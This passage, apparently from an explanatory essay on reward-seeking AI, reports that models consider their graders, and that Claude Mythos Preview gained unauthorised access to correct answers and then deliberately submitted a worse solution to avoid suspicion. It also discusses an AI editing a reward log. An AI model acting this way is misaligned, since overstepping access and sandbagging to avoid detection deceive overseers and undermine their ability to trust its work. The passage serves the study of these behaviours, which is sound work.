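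Some models also consider their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of this in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though the prompts didn't mention grading. When Anthropic suppressed the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. But models don't always aim for a higher score. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

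"Reward" can also refer to several things an agent might pursue. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if AIs that want a high reward in the current episode are plausible, so are AIs with closely related aims. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) predicts which aims training will favour by asking whether pursuing them would cause the AI to be selected. An AI that wants large numbers in the reward log could edit the log without changing the reward that training uses, so training wouldn't reinforce the edit. The gardener's button, however, sends its reward of 10 to the learning algorithm, so each press makes the next one more likely.
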